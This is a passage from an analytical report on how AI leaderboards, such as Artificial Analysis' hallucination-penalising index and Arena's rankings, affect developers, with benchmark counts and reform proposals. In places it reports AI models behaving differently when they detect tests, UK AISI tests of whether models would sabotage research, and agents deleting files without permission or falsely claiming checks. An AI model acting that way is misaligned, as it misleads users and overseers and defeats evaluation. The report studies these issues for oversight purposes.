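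xAI's improvement came at a price. Grok 4.20 was not among the three highest net scores in April, the lowest of which was 20. With a hallucination rate of 17%, this means its accuracy was at most about 32%, down from 39% for Grok 4. Wrong answers fell much further, from 39% of all questions to about 12%. A lawyer or pharmacist would probably accept that trade, but a quiz player wouldn't. An earlier build of Grok 4.20 had a rate of 22%, so xAI could evidently lower the rate without moving to a new generation of model.

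OpenAI went the other way. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy in April, 57%, and a net score of 20, so it got 37% of the questions wrong and abstained on very few. That is a hallucination rate of 86%, which matches the blog post. Across all 6,000 questions, GPT-5.5 still gave fewer wrong answers than GPT-5, which got 49% wrong, because the newer model answered more questions correctly. But when it didn't have the right answer, it was even less likely than GPT-5 to abstain.

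GPT-5.5 nevertheless took first place on the Intelligence Index. With the same accuracy and a rate of 50%, it would have scored another 2.25 points. A penalty of this weight can decide a close contest, but a developer whose model has a strong lead elsewhere can ignore it and still rank first.

Anthropic's models already had low rates when the test appeared. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest rate at launch, 26%, and Anthropic's larger models from June were no better. Among Chinese developers' models, the blog post gives 28% for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Six months after the index changed, rates for leading models still ranged from 17% to 94%, so developers did not all respond in the same way, if they responded at all.

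### The newest models

The October 2026 version of the test, v1.1, has 3,000 questions. Artificial Analysis removed the questions that most models could answer, corrected others and added new ones, so rates on the old and new versions are not comparable. For example, Claude Fable 5's rate of 48% on the old version and Fable 5.1's rate of about 69% on v1.1 do not show that Anthropic's model became less honest.

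The next table gives autumn 2026 results from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The approximate figures and upper limits are calculated from the published scores and rankings.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66% or less | 53% or less | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% or less | 4% | 46 or less |

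No OpenAI model was in the top three for accuracy, hallucination rate or net score, even though the company's GPT-6 Astra was one point behind the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, when version 5.0 of the index appeared.

Out of every 100 questions, Fable 5.1 gets about 9 more right than Gemini 4 Carbon, but also about 17 more wrong. Under version 5.0 of the index, Carbon earns about 10.3 points for this test and Fable about 8.4. If the test's whole 15% weight went to accuracy, Fable would lead by about 1.4 points. The scoring rule therefore reverses the order of two leading models on this test, an effect previously shown only for older or smaller models.

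Developers could also lower their rates by training on the questions, and Artificial Analysis had published 600 of the original 6,000 to help them improve their models. It removed all 600 from v1.1 and published a new sample. When v1.1 launched, the net scores of 86 models on the public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991 and differed by 0.2 points on average. This shows that the two new sets are equally hard, so if a developer's later models do much better on the public set, the likely reason will be that they were trained on it. The results don't rule out that some developers had trained on the old questions.

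### Did the index cause the changes?

The timing for Google and xAI fits the prediction that developers work on what a leaderboard measures. Both had high rates when the test appeared, and within five months those rates had fallen by 38 and 47 points. The test has thousands of questions, so sampling chance cannot explain falls that large, but several other explanations also fit.

Rates were already changing before anyone could respond to the test. GPT-5.1, released a week before AA-Omniscience, had a rate 30 points lower than GPT-5's. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, had a rate of 51%, lower than those of many newer and more capable models. Differences of tens of points between models are therefore normal even when no index penalises errors, so the index is not needed to explain the falls at Google and xAI.

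The test and the falling rates may also have a common cause. Kalai and colleagues had published their preprint two months earlier, and Jackson and colleagues cite it as a reason for penalising wrong guesses. Researchers at Google and xAI could have read the same argument and changed their training without caring about the index.

Customers may be another cause, since a company that uses a model for legal or medical work has good reason to complain about invented facts, whatever the leaderboards measure. Developers also seem to think that reliability now sells. In December 2026, Google DeepMind launched its own test, Humanity's First Exam, which measures how consistently a model answers easy questions correctly. Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that a rival's model led with 92.4%. Google published the test even though it didn't win, which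 suggests that it values reliability for more than its own rank, although running a well-known test also has commercial advantages.

Training methods have improved as well. Developers can now reward a model for abstaining, as Mohamadi and colleagues did, and the effects may carry over to many kinds of task. On Princeton's tracker, which tests agents rather than factual recall, recent leading models were noticeably better calibrated, meaning that their confidence more closely matched their success. Since AA-Omniscience doesn't test agents, this improvement suggests a broader cause than one index.

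The same tracker showed no such steady improvement in discrimination, the ability to distinguish tasks a model will solve from those it won't, which is necessary for abstaining well. A model that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help it choose which questions to skip. If developers reduced hallucination rates only by making models more hesitant to answer, accuracy should fall too, as it did for Grok 4.20. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost almost no accuracy, so it was probably better at recognising its bad guesses.

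A lower rate on the test might also not carry over to ordinary use, because models can sometimes tell when they are being tested and may then behave more carefully. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, built realistic scenarios to see whether three Anthropic models would sabotage research. When the institute ran real work through its software, the models couldn't reliably distinguish the results from the original records, but the invented safety scenarios remained somewhat recognisable. The questions in AA-Omniscience aren't disguised, and an obscure factual question with an instruction to abstain if unsure looks very much like a test.

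Even a model that doesn't detect that it is being tested receives that instruction. Few users would think to add it, and GPT-5-mini's results on SimpleQA showed how much such wording matters. Artificial Analysis could check whether users benefited from the falls in Google's and xAI's rates by also publishing rates measured without the instruction.

These results show that developers can lower the hallucination rate by tens of points in a few months, sometimes with little loss of accuracy. They are weak evidence that the index caused developers to do so. A launch announcement that quoted the rate would show that the company wanted credit for it, but researchers would need to know why the company changed its training to establish that the index was the cause.

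The October change in weights offers another test. It lowered the threshold for the example model from 62.5% to 45%, so developers who tune their models to the index should now let them guess somewhat more. If hallucination rates on v1.1 instead keep falling at companies that compete for first place, other pressures are probably stronger than the index. Researchers will have to compare models on v1.1 alone and wait for ones whose training began after the change.

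In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) also gave more weight to private test questions "to prevent gaming", which complicates the comparison. By version 5.0, tests with private questions or answers made up 60% of the index. A company that had relied on public tests might lose rank for that reason and change several parts of its training at once.

### Arena's Alignment Index

Arena has tried to measure honesty in work that people want done. Its Alignment Index, published on 8 October 2026, compares 27 models across 90,000 agent sessions. It counts failures such as deleting files without permission and falsely claiming to have made checks. Arena names GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 among the highest-scoring models, but says that even leading models fail in consequential ways.

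Arena's tasks come from users with their own files and deadlines. This answers one objection to AA-Omniscience, because a model has less reason to suspect a test when someone asks it to repair a broken project. In one week, Arena's users set agents 160,480 tasks, of which 17.5% were writing code and 10.8% were research. Arena's weakness is that people bring different tasks to different models, and the mix changes over time, whereas every model gets the same questions on AA-Omniscience.

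Rare failures are also hard to compare. If the sessions were divided evenly, each model would have about 3,300, and a failure that occurs in 1% of sessions would turn up about 33 times, give or take 11 by chance. That many sessions would be enough to distinguish a model that fails twice as often, but not one that fails a fifth more often, so small gaps in the ranking are weak evidence of a real difference.

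Arena reports that alignment improved from one generation of models to the next. The index can't have caused this, because developers released those models before it existed. The improvement may reflect better training, pressure from customers or the companies' own safety tests. Since alignment was already improving without the index, further improvement won't by itself show that the index works.

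By early December the index was only two months old, and models released in November had probably finished most of their training before it appeared. There is no sign yet that the index has changed how any developer trains a model.

Arena's more prominent rankings also give developers little reason to respond. Alignment has its own tab on the agent leaderboard, separate from the coding ranking. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) had 69 models and more than a million sessions by 22 November, and Claude Fable 5.2 led it by 107 points. That ranking combines four signals: whether the model completed the task, whether the user praised it or complained, how well it followed corrections, and how reliably it ran commands. An agent that falsely claims to have tested its code may lose points if the user finds out and complains, but it could gain points if the user believes the claim.

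## Interviews, surveys and counts of what developers report

Researchers can also ask developers how leaderboards affect their work, or count the tests on which companies publish results. This evidence is relevant to two predictions from the law school research: that developers will increasingly report results on the same tests, and that they will devote fewer staff and less attention to qualities that no leaderboard measures.

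### Researchers who distrust leaderboards

For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer science researchers for 30 to 45 minutes each. Five were PhD students, one a master's student and two postdoctoral researchers. They recruited participants through the University of Waterloo's computer science department and referrals.

The paper's main finding, that all eight participants distrusted leaderboards but used them anyway, is stronger than its own counts support. Five had known little or nothing about leaderboards before the study, so they can hardly have relied on them. Only three described using a ranking to narrow down their options.

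Those three used rankings as a rough starting point to narrow down which models to try. The three who studied language processing had another reason to pay attention to rankings: reviewers of their papers expect comparisons with the highest-ranked models, even though both researchers and reviewers may distrust the rankings. The other participants reported no such pressure. Seven of the eight chose models mainly on colleagues' recommendations.

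All eight participants preferred vote-based leaderboards to fixed benchmarks, partly because votes were easier to understand. One participant couldn't say what an MMLU score of 68% or 72% meant. But voting is also the method most likely to reward a convincing mistake. Seven participants wanted leaderboards to show prices, while far fewer asked for failure and hallucination rates.

These eight people use models but do not decide how companies train them, whereas Espeland and Sauder's interviewees included the deans who set law schools' budgets. There seem to be few public interviews with the deans' counterparts at frontier AI companies. The closest are the *New York Times*'s interviews with OpenAI employees, which did not deal with leaderboards.

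Other interviews with people in the industry record plenty of dissatisfaction with benchmarks but little about company decisions. *More than Marketing?* (2024), a study of how practitioners use benchmarks, logged 76 remarks about problems with existing benchmarks, 35 about areas that needed more benchmarks and 14 about areas that had enough. In *Beyond the leaderboard*, an article on IBM's website, Brodsky quotes Gabe Goodhart, a chief architect at the company, warning of models that have "simply memorized the shape of the problem". IBM builds models itself, but he was describing a general risk, not a decision IBM had made.

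### Which tests developers publish

Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, recorded every benchmark that 11 developers featured when they announced 139 models in 2025. They found 231 benchmarks, of which 146 (63.2%) were each used by only one developer. Even the most popular, the mathematics competition AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements.

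Counting every benchmark equally exaggerates the differences between developers, so this is weaker evidence against the idea that they are growing alike than it looks. Suppose ten companies each report results on the same eight benchmarks and on 12 that no other company uses. Of the 128 benchmarks, 94% would be reported by only one company each, yet 40% of every company's list would be identical. In the data that Baack and colleagues collected, about 17 benchmarks appeared in the announcements of at least six of the 11 developers. The data also cover image and video models, which share few benchmarks with chatbots.

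Developers therefore seem to share a small core of tests, while many other tests are particular to individual developers. The data cover a single year, so they can't be used to check the prediction that the core is growing.

The core also differs between groups of developers. LiveCodeBench, a programming test, was the most popular benchmark for open-weight models but 14th for closed ones. MMMU, which asks questions about images, ranked second among Western developers and 30th among Chinese ones. Haunschild and Miner found that companies tend to copy certain kinds of company, which might explain these differences. But developers in the same group may also choose the same benchmarks because they have similar customers.

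Unlike law schools, AI developers can write the test themselves. Developers had at least partly created 36 of the 231 benchmarks and then used them on their own models. OpenAI alone featured ten of its own. *GardenBench* (2026) gives a later example, BioMysteryBench, which Anthropic developed to test its own model and featured at the launch of Claude Fable 5. So benchmarks may shape models, but companies also build benchmarks around what they want their models to be known for.

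Companies also differ in what they say a test measures. Only 53.7% of the announcements that featured LiveCodeBench presented it as a test of coding. Others listed it under reasoning or agents, and xAI once labelled it "Cost-efficient Intelligence". Baack and colleagues conclude that companies use featured benchmarks as much for marketing as for measurement.

### Ability tests and safety tests

The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI), compares developers' reporting on nine well-known ability benchmarks with their reporting on nine "responsible AI" benchmarks, which cover bias, security, factual accuracy and manipulation. The table shows how many benchmarks from each set developers reported for seven prominent models.

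| Model | Ability tests, out of 9 | Responsible AI tests, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 8 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 | 8 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3 | 0 |
| Mistral 3 Large | 3 | 1 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0 | 0 |
| All seven | 36 of 63 (57%) | 5 of 63 (8%) |

Stanford HAI calls the ability benchmarks a shared standard, while Baack and colleagues found fragmentation. The findings differ mostly because Stanford HAI started with famous tests and checked who reported them, whereas Baack and colleagues started with the announcements and listed everything in them.

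The choice of tests also matters for the second column. Some of the nine are obscure, such as MakeMePay, and a different list might have produced a smaller gap. The count also appears to have missed a result for Grok 4.1. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) lists two such tests for that model's release, one of sycophancy and one of hazardous knowledge called WMDP. Stanford HAI's list includes WMDP, but its table shows no result for the model.

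The gap would remain large even with a few corrections. It doesn't show that developers neglect safety, because they also run internal tests that they rarely publish in a form others can compare, as Stanford HAI acknowledges. Developers have also become more secretive in general. Their average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates disclosure, fell from 58 to 40 in 2025.

Launch announcements are even more one-sided. Baack and colleagues found no benchmarks for bias or resistance to malicious instructions in any of them, although two health benchmarks partly concerned safety. Companies usually put such results in model cards, technical documents that fewer customers read. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both used BBQ, a test of social bias, for recent models. Developers can evidently settle on the same safety test without a prominent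 leaderboard to reward them.

Factual accuracy gets more publicity than safety. SimpleQA was the eighth most popular benchmark in the 2025 announcements. Its popularity is only partly good for honesty, because the accuracy score that developers often quote rewards guessing. Of the 231 benchmarks, 11 tested factuality, compared with 51 for mathematics and 25 for coding.

Newer benchmarks have tended to measure things other than factuality. Two of the 11 factuality benchmarks dated from 2025, compared with all 12 benchmarks for strategic planning by agents. This suggests that benchmark designers' attention shifted towards planning, though the numbers are small and a field may not need a new factuality test every year.

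None of these counts measures how many people a company has working on honesty. A developer could expand its honesty team and advertise only mathematics scores, or advertise a safety test that a single employee ran in an afternoon. The prediction about lost staff and attention therefore remains untested.

### Two companies' launches in 2026

Comparing launches by OpenAI and Anthropic illustrates how much the featured tests overlap. The OpenAI tests come from its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, from The Next Web (2026), and from a review by the software company Vellum. The Anthropic tests come from *GardenBench* and from Vellum's review of Claude Fable 5.1.

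| Kind of test | OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic: Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding and command line | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | SWE-bench, Terminal-Bench |
| Science | a science workflow test | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, BioMysteryBench |
| Cybersecurity | ExploitBench | a cybersecurity test |
| Computer use | Agents' Last Exam, OSWorld 2.0, ScreenSpot-Pro | |
| Mathematics and puzzles | FrontierMath Tier 4, ARC-AGI-3 | |

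The science workflow test is almost certainly Terminal-Bench-Science, because both sources give the same 22.4% score for an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The two companies therefore share two of 11 tests, or three of 10 if their cybersecurity tests are also the same. The full results tables probably overlap more, since this comparison covers only the tests that the sources single out.

None of these tests measures whether a model admits what it doesn't know, though ARC-AGI-3 mildly penalises errors by lowering a model's score for wasted moves. OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra as the world's most intelligent and best-aligned model, so it apparently thinks alignment appeals to customers. But the scores it presented with that claim were for mathematics, puzzles and hacking.

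### From a few datasets to many benchmarks

Concern about sameness in machine learning is older than chatbots. Jung and colleagues cite a 2021 study of reused datasets by Bernard Koch and others. Branford and Kraft cite the same study to argue that a few elite institutions create the most influential benchmarks.

Benchmark turnover is faster now. Of the benchmarks in the 2025 launch announcements, 71.9% were no more than about three years old. A few old tests are still in use. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* lists 11 releases between April 2025 and March 2026, and developers reported a version of MMLU, which dates from 2020, for at least eight of them.

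Companies have also gained more control over the tests. Among benchmark authors in the 2025 announcements, 43.9% were from industry and 39.0% from academia. The industry share was 64.5% for benchmarks that were new that year and featured by Western developers.

Branford and Kraft's *The Benchmark Trap* explains why this might matter even if nobody cheats. Once a benchmark becomes a standard, doing well on it brings citations, customers and trust. Researchers who want recognition must compete on it, so whoever designs the popular benchmarks also directs other people's work. Projects that don't translate into a score, such as local studies of harm, become less likely to be noticed, as does work on languages that the main benchmarks don't cover.

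Branford and Kraft draw on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who argued that injustice can result from many people making individually reasonable choices. They call the injustice of benchmarking avoidable, because large companies have the power to change the system. OpenAI tried to use that power in February, when it recommended that other developers stop reporting SWE-bench Verified scores.

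Branford and Kraft's argument plausibly explains how a whole field could narrow without anyone intending it. But it is conceptual and includes no new data, such as a count of researchers who abandoned a project because it would not produce a score. The variety in launch announcements suggests that developers have more room to choose their own standards than their account implies, though smaller research groups may have less freedom.

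Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues make a similar argument. They say that when one way of selecting ideas dominates, ideas that don't fit it have nowhere to develop. They expect this to be especially harmful to alignment and safety, which may depend on discoveries that nobody can specify in advance. Their argument is very hard to test, because an idea that nobody pursued leaves little trace.

### Rules, copying and professional habits

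DiMaggio and Powell's three pressures help classify the reasons developers report the same tests. The evidence for coercive pressure, such as government rules, is thin. Branford and Kraft point out that the European Union's AI Act calls for benchmarking the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk systems. Such a law could direct attention towards reliability, but it does not require a high rank on any leaderboard.

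Government backing doesn't automatically produce shared tests. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) looked at organisations in India's state-supported AI programme and found that, as of August 2026, ten had either released no model or published no standard scores in the areas the paper assessed.

There is better evidence of mimetic pressure, which leads developers to copy one another. Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-bench Verified spread quickly through launch announcements. Companies also print their rivals' scores beside their own, as Anthropic did with GPT-5.6 Sol in its table for Fable 5.1. A developer that wants to appear in such comparisons has a reason to run the tests its rivals ran.

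In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published evidence contradicted about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam. More than 60% of the exam's appearances in that year's announcements came after the report. Baack and colleagues take this as a sign that a benchmark's quality has little effect on its popularity.

However, those subjects make up only about 18% of the exam, so the disputed answers would be roughly 5% of the total. The exam was also new that year, so it would naturally appear more often in the later months as its use spread. Companies may have known about the errors and reasonably judged the exam good enough.

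Copying also complicates research that uses companies' choices as a guide to which tests matter. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) selected benchmarks that appeared in at least two of five recent release reports, treating them as tests that several developers had chosen independently. If the second company included a test because the first had, its choice is weaker evidence of the test's value.

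Normative pressure comes from people's training and profession. The language researchers in Waterloo felt it when reviewers demanded comparisons with the leading models. Graduates may continue making such comparisons when they join companies, but Sadeghi and colleagues did not follow anyone from university to an employer.

### Specialisation, customers and shared science

Developers also have good reasons to differentiate their models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page presents the model as a leader in "coding, finance, and the sciences", not as the best at everything. According to Vellum, OpenAI's published results for GPT-6 Astra put Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 slightly ahead on agentic coding. Jung and colleagues found that model rankings on Arena varied considerably with the subject of the request, so models with nearly the same overall score can have different strengths.

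Overall scores at the top of Arena have moved closer together. Stanford HAI reports that the best models of the four leading companies were within 25 points of one another in March 2026, compared with about 97 points for the top four models in the previous year's report. It expects cost, speed and reliability to matter more as abilities become harder to tell apart. If so, developers could give reliability more attention, because a few extra points on Arena would no longer make a company stand out.

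Where developers do become alike, customers may be the cause. OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra quotes the trading firm Jane Street on how the model did on the firm's own coding tests. The legal AI company Harvey praises the model because it "surfaces unsupported assumptions". OpenAI naturally chose flattering quotations, but Jane Street and Harvey can make the same demands of every developer, which would push them all towards better coding and more careful legal work without any public ranking.

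Shared science can have the same effect. Tests of agents became more common in 2025, which might mean that benchmarks drew companies towards agents. Equally, models may have become good enough to act as agents, so companies began to sell them and researchers began to test them. Counts of published benchmarks cannot show which explanation is right, because the models and the tests would change at about the same time in either case.

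The best way to separate these explanations is to look for abilities that leaderboards reward but few customers need. For example, few businesses need a model that can solve school competition problems, so customer demand poorly explains the popularity of AIME 2025. Shared science explains it better, because answers that a program can check are convenient for both training and ranking.

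## Rules that could change what leaderboards reward

Operators can change what developers gain from a leaderboard by changing its rules, and they don't need anyone's permission. Governments, customers and the ranked companies can also apply pressure, though usually more slowly. A rule will fail if it is easier to get round than to follow.

### What Arena has changed since the audit

In 2025, Singh and colleagues made five recommendations to Arena. The table compares them with Arena's policy as of October 2026, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

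| Recommendation | Arena's policy in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Not adopted: private results go only to the developer |
| Cap private variants, for example at three at a time | Not adopted: developers may test several, with no stated limit |
| Retire equal shares of closed, open-weight and open-source models | Not adopted |
| Choose the pairs that voters see so as to reduce uncertainty fastest | Not adopted: a public model's chance of appearing is "typically uniform", with adjustments |
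| List every retired model | Adopted |

LMArena's promises were more modest, and it has mostly kept them. In its reply to the audit, it said it would state openly that all developers may test several variants, and it has since done so in its *Chatbot Arena Policy*. It also promised to mark retired models, and the policy set up a public list from 15 June 2025. Only a new count like the audit team's could show whether the list is complete.

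The third promise was to label a score "provisional" until the released model had 2,000 fresh votes, if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. The "preliminary" tag that Arena introduced that September covers more models, because it applies to any model tested anonymously. It is also vaguer, because the policy removes the tag after "enough fresh votes" without giving a number.

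Arena has therefore become more open about its own conduct, but it has not accepted the two recommendations that would restrict developers most.

### Publishing every score or limiting the attempts

If Arena published every variant's score, a developer could still release its best performer, but readers would know how many variants it had tested. Ten variants scoring within a few points of one another would suggest that the top scorer was lucky. According to its FAQ, Arena currently adds a model's score to the public board only if the model meets both the developer's criteria for release and Arena's requirements.

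Full publication would also let anyone compare the released model with the rejected ones. That would help settle whether companies release the version that Arena's voters like best, which the audit could not determine.

A cap on the number of variants would reduce the gain from choosing among them without revealing anything about them. Under the assumptions used earlier for variants that differ in strength, the average gain after 3,000 votes each falls from about 42 points with 27 variants to about 18 with three. But the auditors' example caps only the variants tested at the same time, so a developer could test three, withdraw them and test three more, reaching 27 after nine rounds. A cap for each released model would be harder to evade, although Arena would have to decide when a variant counts as a new model.

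Either rule might favour the largest companies, because they can run similar tests elsewhere. OpenAI sometimes asks ChatGPT users to choose between two answers, so it could learn which version of a model people prefer without entering any on Arena, whereas a start-up with few users could not. Willison's suggestion of a footnote giving the number of versions tested would have the same weakness, but it would take Arena almost no effort.

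The preliminary tag warns readers that luck may have inflated a score, but it doesn't correct the score. Suppose a developer tests 27 identical copies of a model with 3,000 votes each and keeps the best, whose score will be about 13 points too high. After 2,000 fresh votes, about 8 of those points would remain if Arena still counted the old votes, and none would remain if it discarded them. Arena can do this, and in July 2026 it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four boards using only votes from 1 July onwards, though it gave no reason in its changelog.

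### Ranking the model that people can use

After the Llama 4 episode, Arena promised in a statement quoted by Willison to update its policies so the confusion would not recur. Under the current rules, a ranked model must be generally available to the public. A developer that wants a score at launch, before general release, must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and must announce publicly that the release will follow within two weeks. If the two models differ, Arena removes the score until it can test the public version.

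Meta could not have listed its experimental version of Maverick under these rules, because it never offered that version to the public. Its listing was the clearest known case of a leaderboard score that came from a different model than the one released. The rules do not stop a company from tuning its public model to please voters, and may encourage it, since the company must now release the version it wants listed.

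Arena's policy dated 30 April 2026 allowed a developer to choose the system prompt for its ranked model. Arena has since tightened the wording by removing that permission, but the current version doesn't forbid the practice. It also doesn't explain how Arena would discover that a released model differs from the tested one.

A developer can also comply while most of its customers use a model or setting other than the one listed. Many entries Arena added in autumn 2026 are for a model's highest setting, such as GPT-6 Astra (Max). These entries are labelled accurately, but someone using a cheaper setting may get worse answers. Developers can also replace a listed model after keeping it available for 30 days.

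### Secret questions, new questions and better scoring

Keeping questions secret makes it harder to train on them, and many operators already do it. Artificial Analysis gives private questions or answers 60% of the weight in its index, and ARC Prize compares public and semi-private scores. But outsiders can't check secret questions. FutureHouse found disputed answers in Humanity's Last Exam only because it could read the questions. Secrecy also fails if a competitor holds the answers, as OpenAI did for most of FrontierMath.

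Developers can fit a model to a hidden test without seeing the questions, by submitting many versions and keeping the changes that raise the score. Moritz Hardt and Avrim Blum proposed the Ladder in 2015 to prevent this, and Gordienko and colleagues list it among the formal work on gaming. The Ladder reports a new score only if it beats the developer's previous best by a set margin. With a margin of one point, a developer whose best score is 70 would still see 70 after submitting a version that scored 70.4. This rule keeps developers from accumulating small gains that come from luck, although they might get extra attempts by submitting under another name.

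Replacing the questions limits both problems but makes old and new scores impossible to compare. Even changing the grader can change scores. In August 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the models that grade three of its tests and updated a fourth test. Most models' index scores changed by less than a point, but Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points without any change to the model. If an operator rescores old models, as Artificial Analysis did, companies cannot present such a gain as progress.

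Operators also need to check their own scoring rules for mistakes. Until 30 September 2026, Arena's steerability score for agents counted only whether a model fixed a mistake after the user corrected it. A model that made ten mistakes and fixed nine would have outscored one that made a single mistake and didn't fix it. Arena now judges every turn it can, so getting things right the first time counts. In October, it made a similar change to a score for command-line work, which had given no credit to models that never made an error.

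Operators can also make a composite ranking harder to manipulate by changing how it combines tests. MTEB, a leaderboard for models that turn text into numbers for searching, uses the Borda count, which gives models points for their rank on each test. In calculations by Gordienko and colleagues, the hardest rule to rig was mean win rate, which they say produces the same order as the Borda count when there are no ties.

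### Putting honesty in the main ranking

A penalty for wrong answers changes developers' incentives most if it affects the score they advertise. Artificial Analysis has tried this, but the results are mixed, and it is unclear whether its index caused them. Arena measures honesty in a separate Alignment Index, which developers can more easily ignore.

Separate measures are also easy to change. On 18 November 2026 Arena reorganised its agent board around six indexes and retired its Tool Hallucination measure, according to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes*. The Alignment Index covers some related failures, such as false claims of completion, so retiring the measure may be no loss. But a company is unlikely to spend months improving a score that might not exist when its next model comes out.

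Under a weighted penalty, better coding can offset invented answers, as it did when GPT-5.5 took first place despite a hallucination rate of 86%. An operator could instead require a minimum honesty score before ranking a model, so that coding skill could not compensate for falling short. Developers would then have a strong reason to reach the minimum but little reason to exceed it, and they would press the operator to set it low. They could also train models to be careful only on questions that look like tests, which is a weakness of any honesty score.

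### A leaderboard paid by the companies it ranks

An operator's willingness to adopt strict rules may depend on who pays it. In September 2025 LMArena began selling evaluations to AI developers and other businesses. By June 2026 its revenue was running at $100 million a year, as its chief executive Anastasios Angelopoulos announced in *$100M in eight months*. In October the company raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January, according to the HedgeCo.Net article *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

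Arena's revenue had more than tripled since December, but Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports that this revenue depends on customers' usage and is not recurring. A dissatisfied customer could therefore cut its spending quickly. If a few large developers provide most of the money, each has considerable influence over Arena even without asking for favours. Khosla Ventures and Lightspeed, which led Arena's October funding round, also have a financial interest in developers, having invested in OpenAI and Anthropic respectively.

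Arena's defence is that its business depends on trust. When LMArena announced that it would become a company, it promised that the leaderboard would "never be biased towards (or against) any provider". When it launched the paid service, it added that it would rank all public models by the same method "regardless of any commercial interest". It also promised to keep important datasets public and to offer flexible prices to non-profit institutions and developers of open-weight models.

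The site's design supports this defence. The public votes without knowing the models' names, and anyone can inspect the code that turns votes into ratings. Selling a rank outright would be difficult, and disastrous if anyone found out. There is no evidence that Arena has changed a score for a customer.

The conflict is more likely to affect decisions that aren't visible in the rating code, such as how often a model appears, how many private variants a developer can test and which rules Arena adopts. Outsiders can't fully check these decisions because Arena releases only a fraction of its data. The audit found unequal treatment before Arena had a paid product, so payment can't have caused it. But ending secret scores, the reform Singh and colleagues wanted most, would now threaten something close to what Arena sells.

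Other operators also depend on companies they rank. In November 2026 Artificial Analysis launched a test of office work in partnership with Google DeepMind. Scale AI, which sells training data to developers, started a rival to Arena in September 2025, a few months after Meta bought 49% of Scale AI.

### What reform did for credit ratings and pollution audits

Credit rating agencies have had the same conflict of interest since the 1970s, when they began charging bond issuers instead of the investors who read the ratings. An agency that grades strictly may lose the issuer to a competitor. Before the financial crisis of 2008, agencies gave top grades to many mortgage securities that later collapsed. In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act exposed the agencies to heavier legal and regulatory penalties but still let issuers pay for ratings.

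*Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, a large study of corporate bonds by Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, found no evidence that the law had made ratings more accurate. Agencies gave lower ratings, including more low ratings to companies that did not go on to default, and their downgrades became less informative. The agencies seem to have protected themselves by being pessimistic.

The effect was strongest in industries where Fitch, the smallest of the three main agencies, had a small market share. In a 2014 summary for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, the researchers reported that the odds of a false warning in those industries rose by a factor of 8.21, which would raise a 1% rate of false warnings to nearly 8%. They attribute this to reputation, because Moody's and Standard & Poor's had more future income to lose where they faced less competition.

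Jankowitsch, Ottonello and Subrahmanyam's *Regulation, Asset Complexity, and the Informativeness of Credit Ratings* reached a more favourable conclusion. It measured how market prices responded to rating changes and found that ratings became more informative after the law, except for highly complex assets. Both studies compare ratings before and after one law that followed a financial crisis, so neither can fully separate the law's effect from the recovery's.

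If either result carries over to AI, penalties alone are a poor remedy. A leaderboard operator who feared lawsuits might attach warnings to every score, which would protect the operator without helping buyers. General-purpose models are also very complex products, and Jankowitsch and colleagues found no improvement for complex assets.

Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when 59% did, according to a summary of the research by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues. Many reports put emissions just below the legal limit. A reform then changed who chose and paid the auditors.

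The researchers tested a different system on 233 of 473 plants and left the others as they were. According to 3ie, an organisation that promotes impact evaluations, the new system assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had independent agencies repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, it also paid auditors a bonus for accuracy. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo and colleagues report that auditors became more truthful and that the plants cut their pollution.

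This is stronger evidence than the Dodd-Frank studies, because the plants that got the new system were chosen at random. But the changes were introduced together, so the trial can't show whether random assignment, central payment or repeat measurements mattered most.

An equivalent for AI would have developers pay into a common fund, with an independent body assigning evaluators and repeating some of their tests. A developer could still tune its model to the tests, but it could no longer choose a more lenient evaluator. Getting companies to take part would be difficult. Gujarat's government required audits by law, but developers don't have to appear on Arena. The idea has made little progress even in finance, which is heavily regulated. Dodd-Frank required the US Securities and Exchange Commission to study a system for assigning raters to complex securities, and the commission published its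 study in 2012 but never introduced the system.

### Law, official guidance and purchasing

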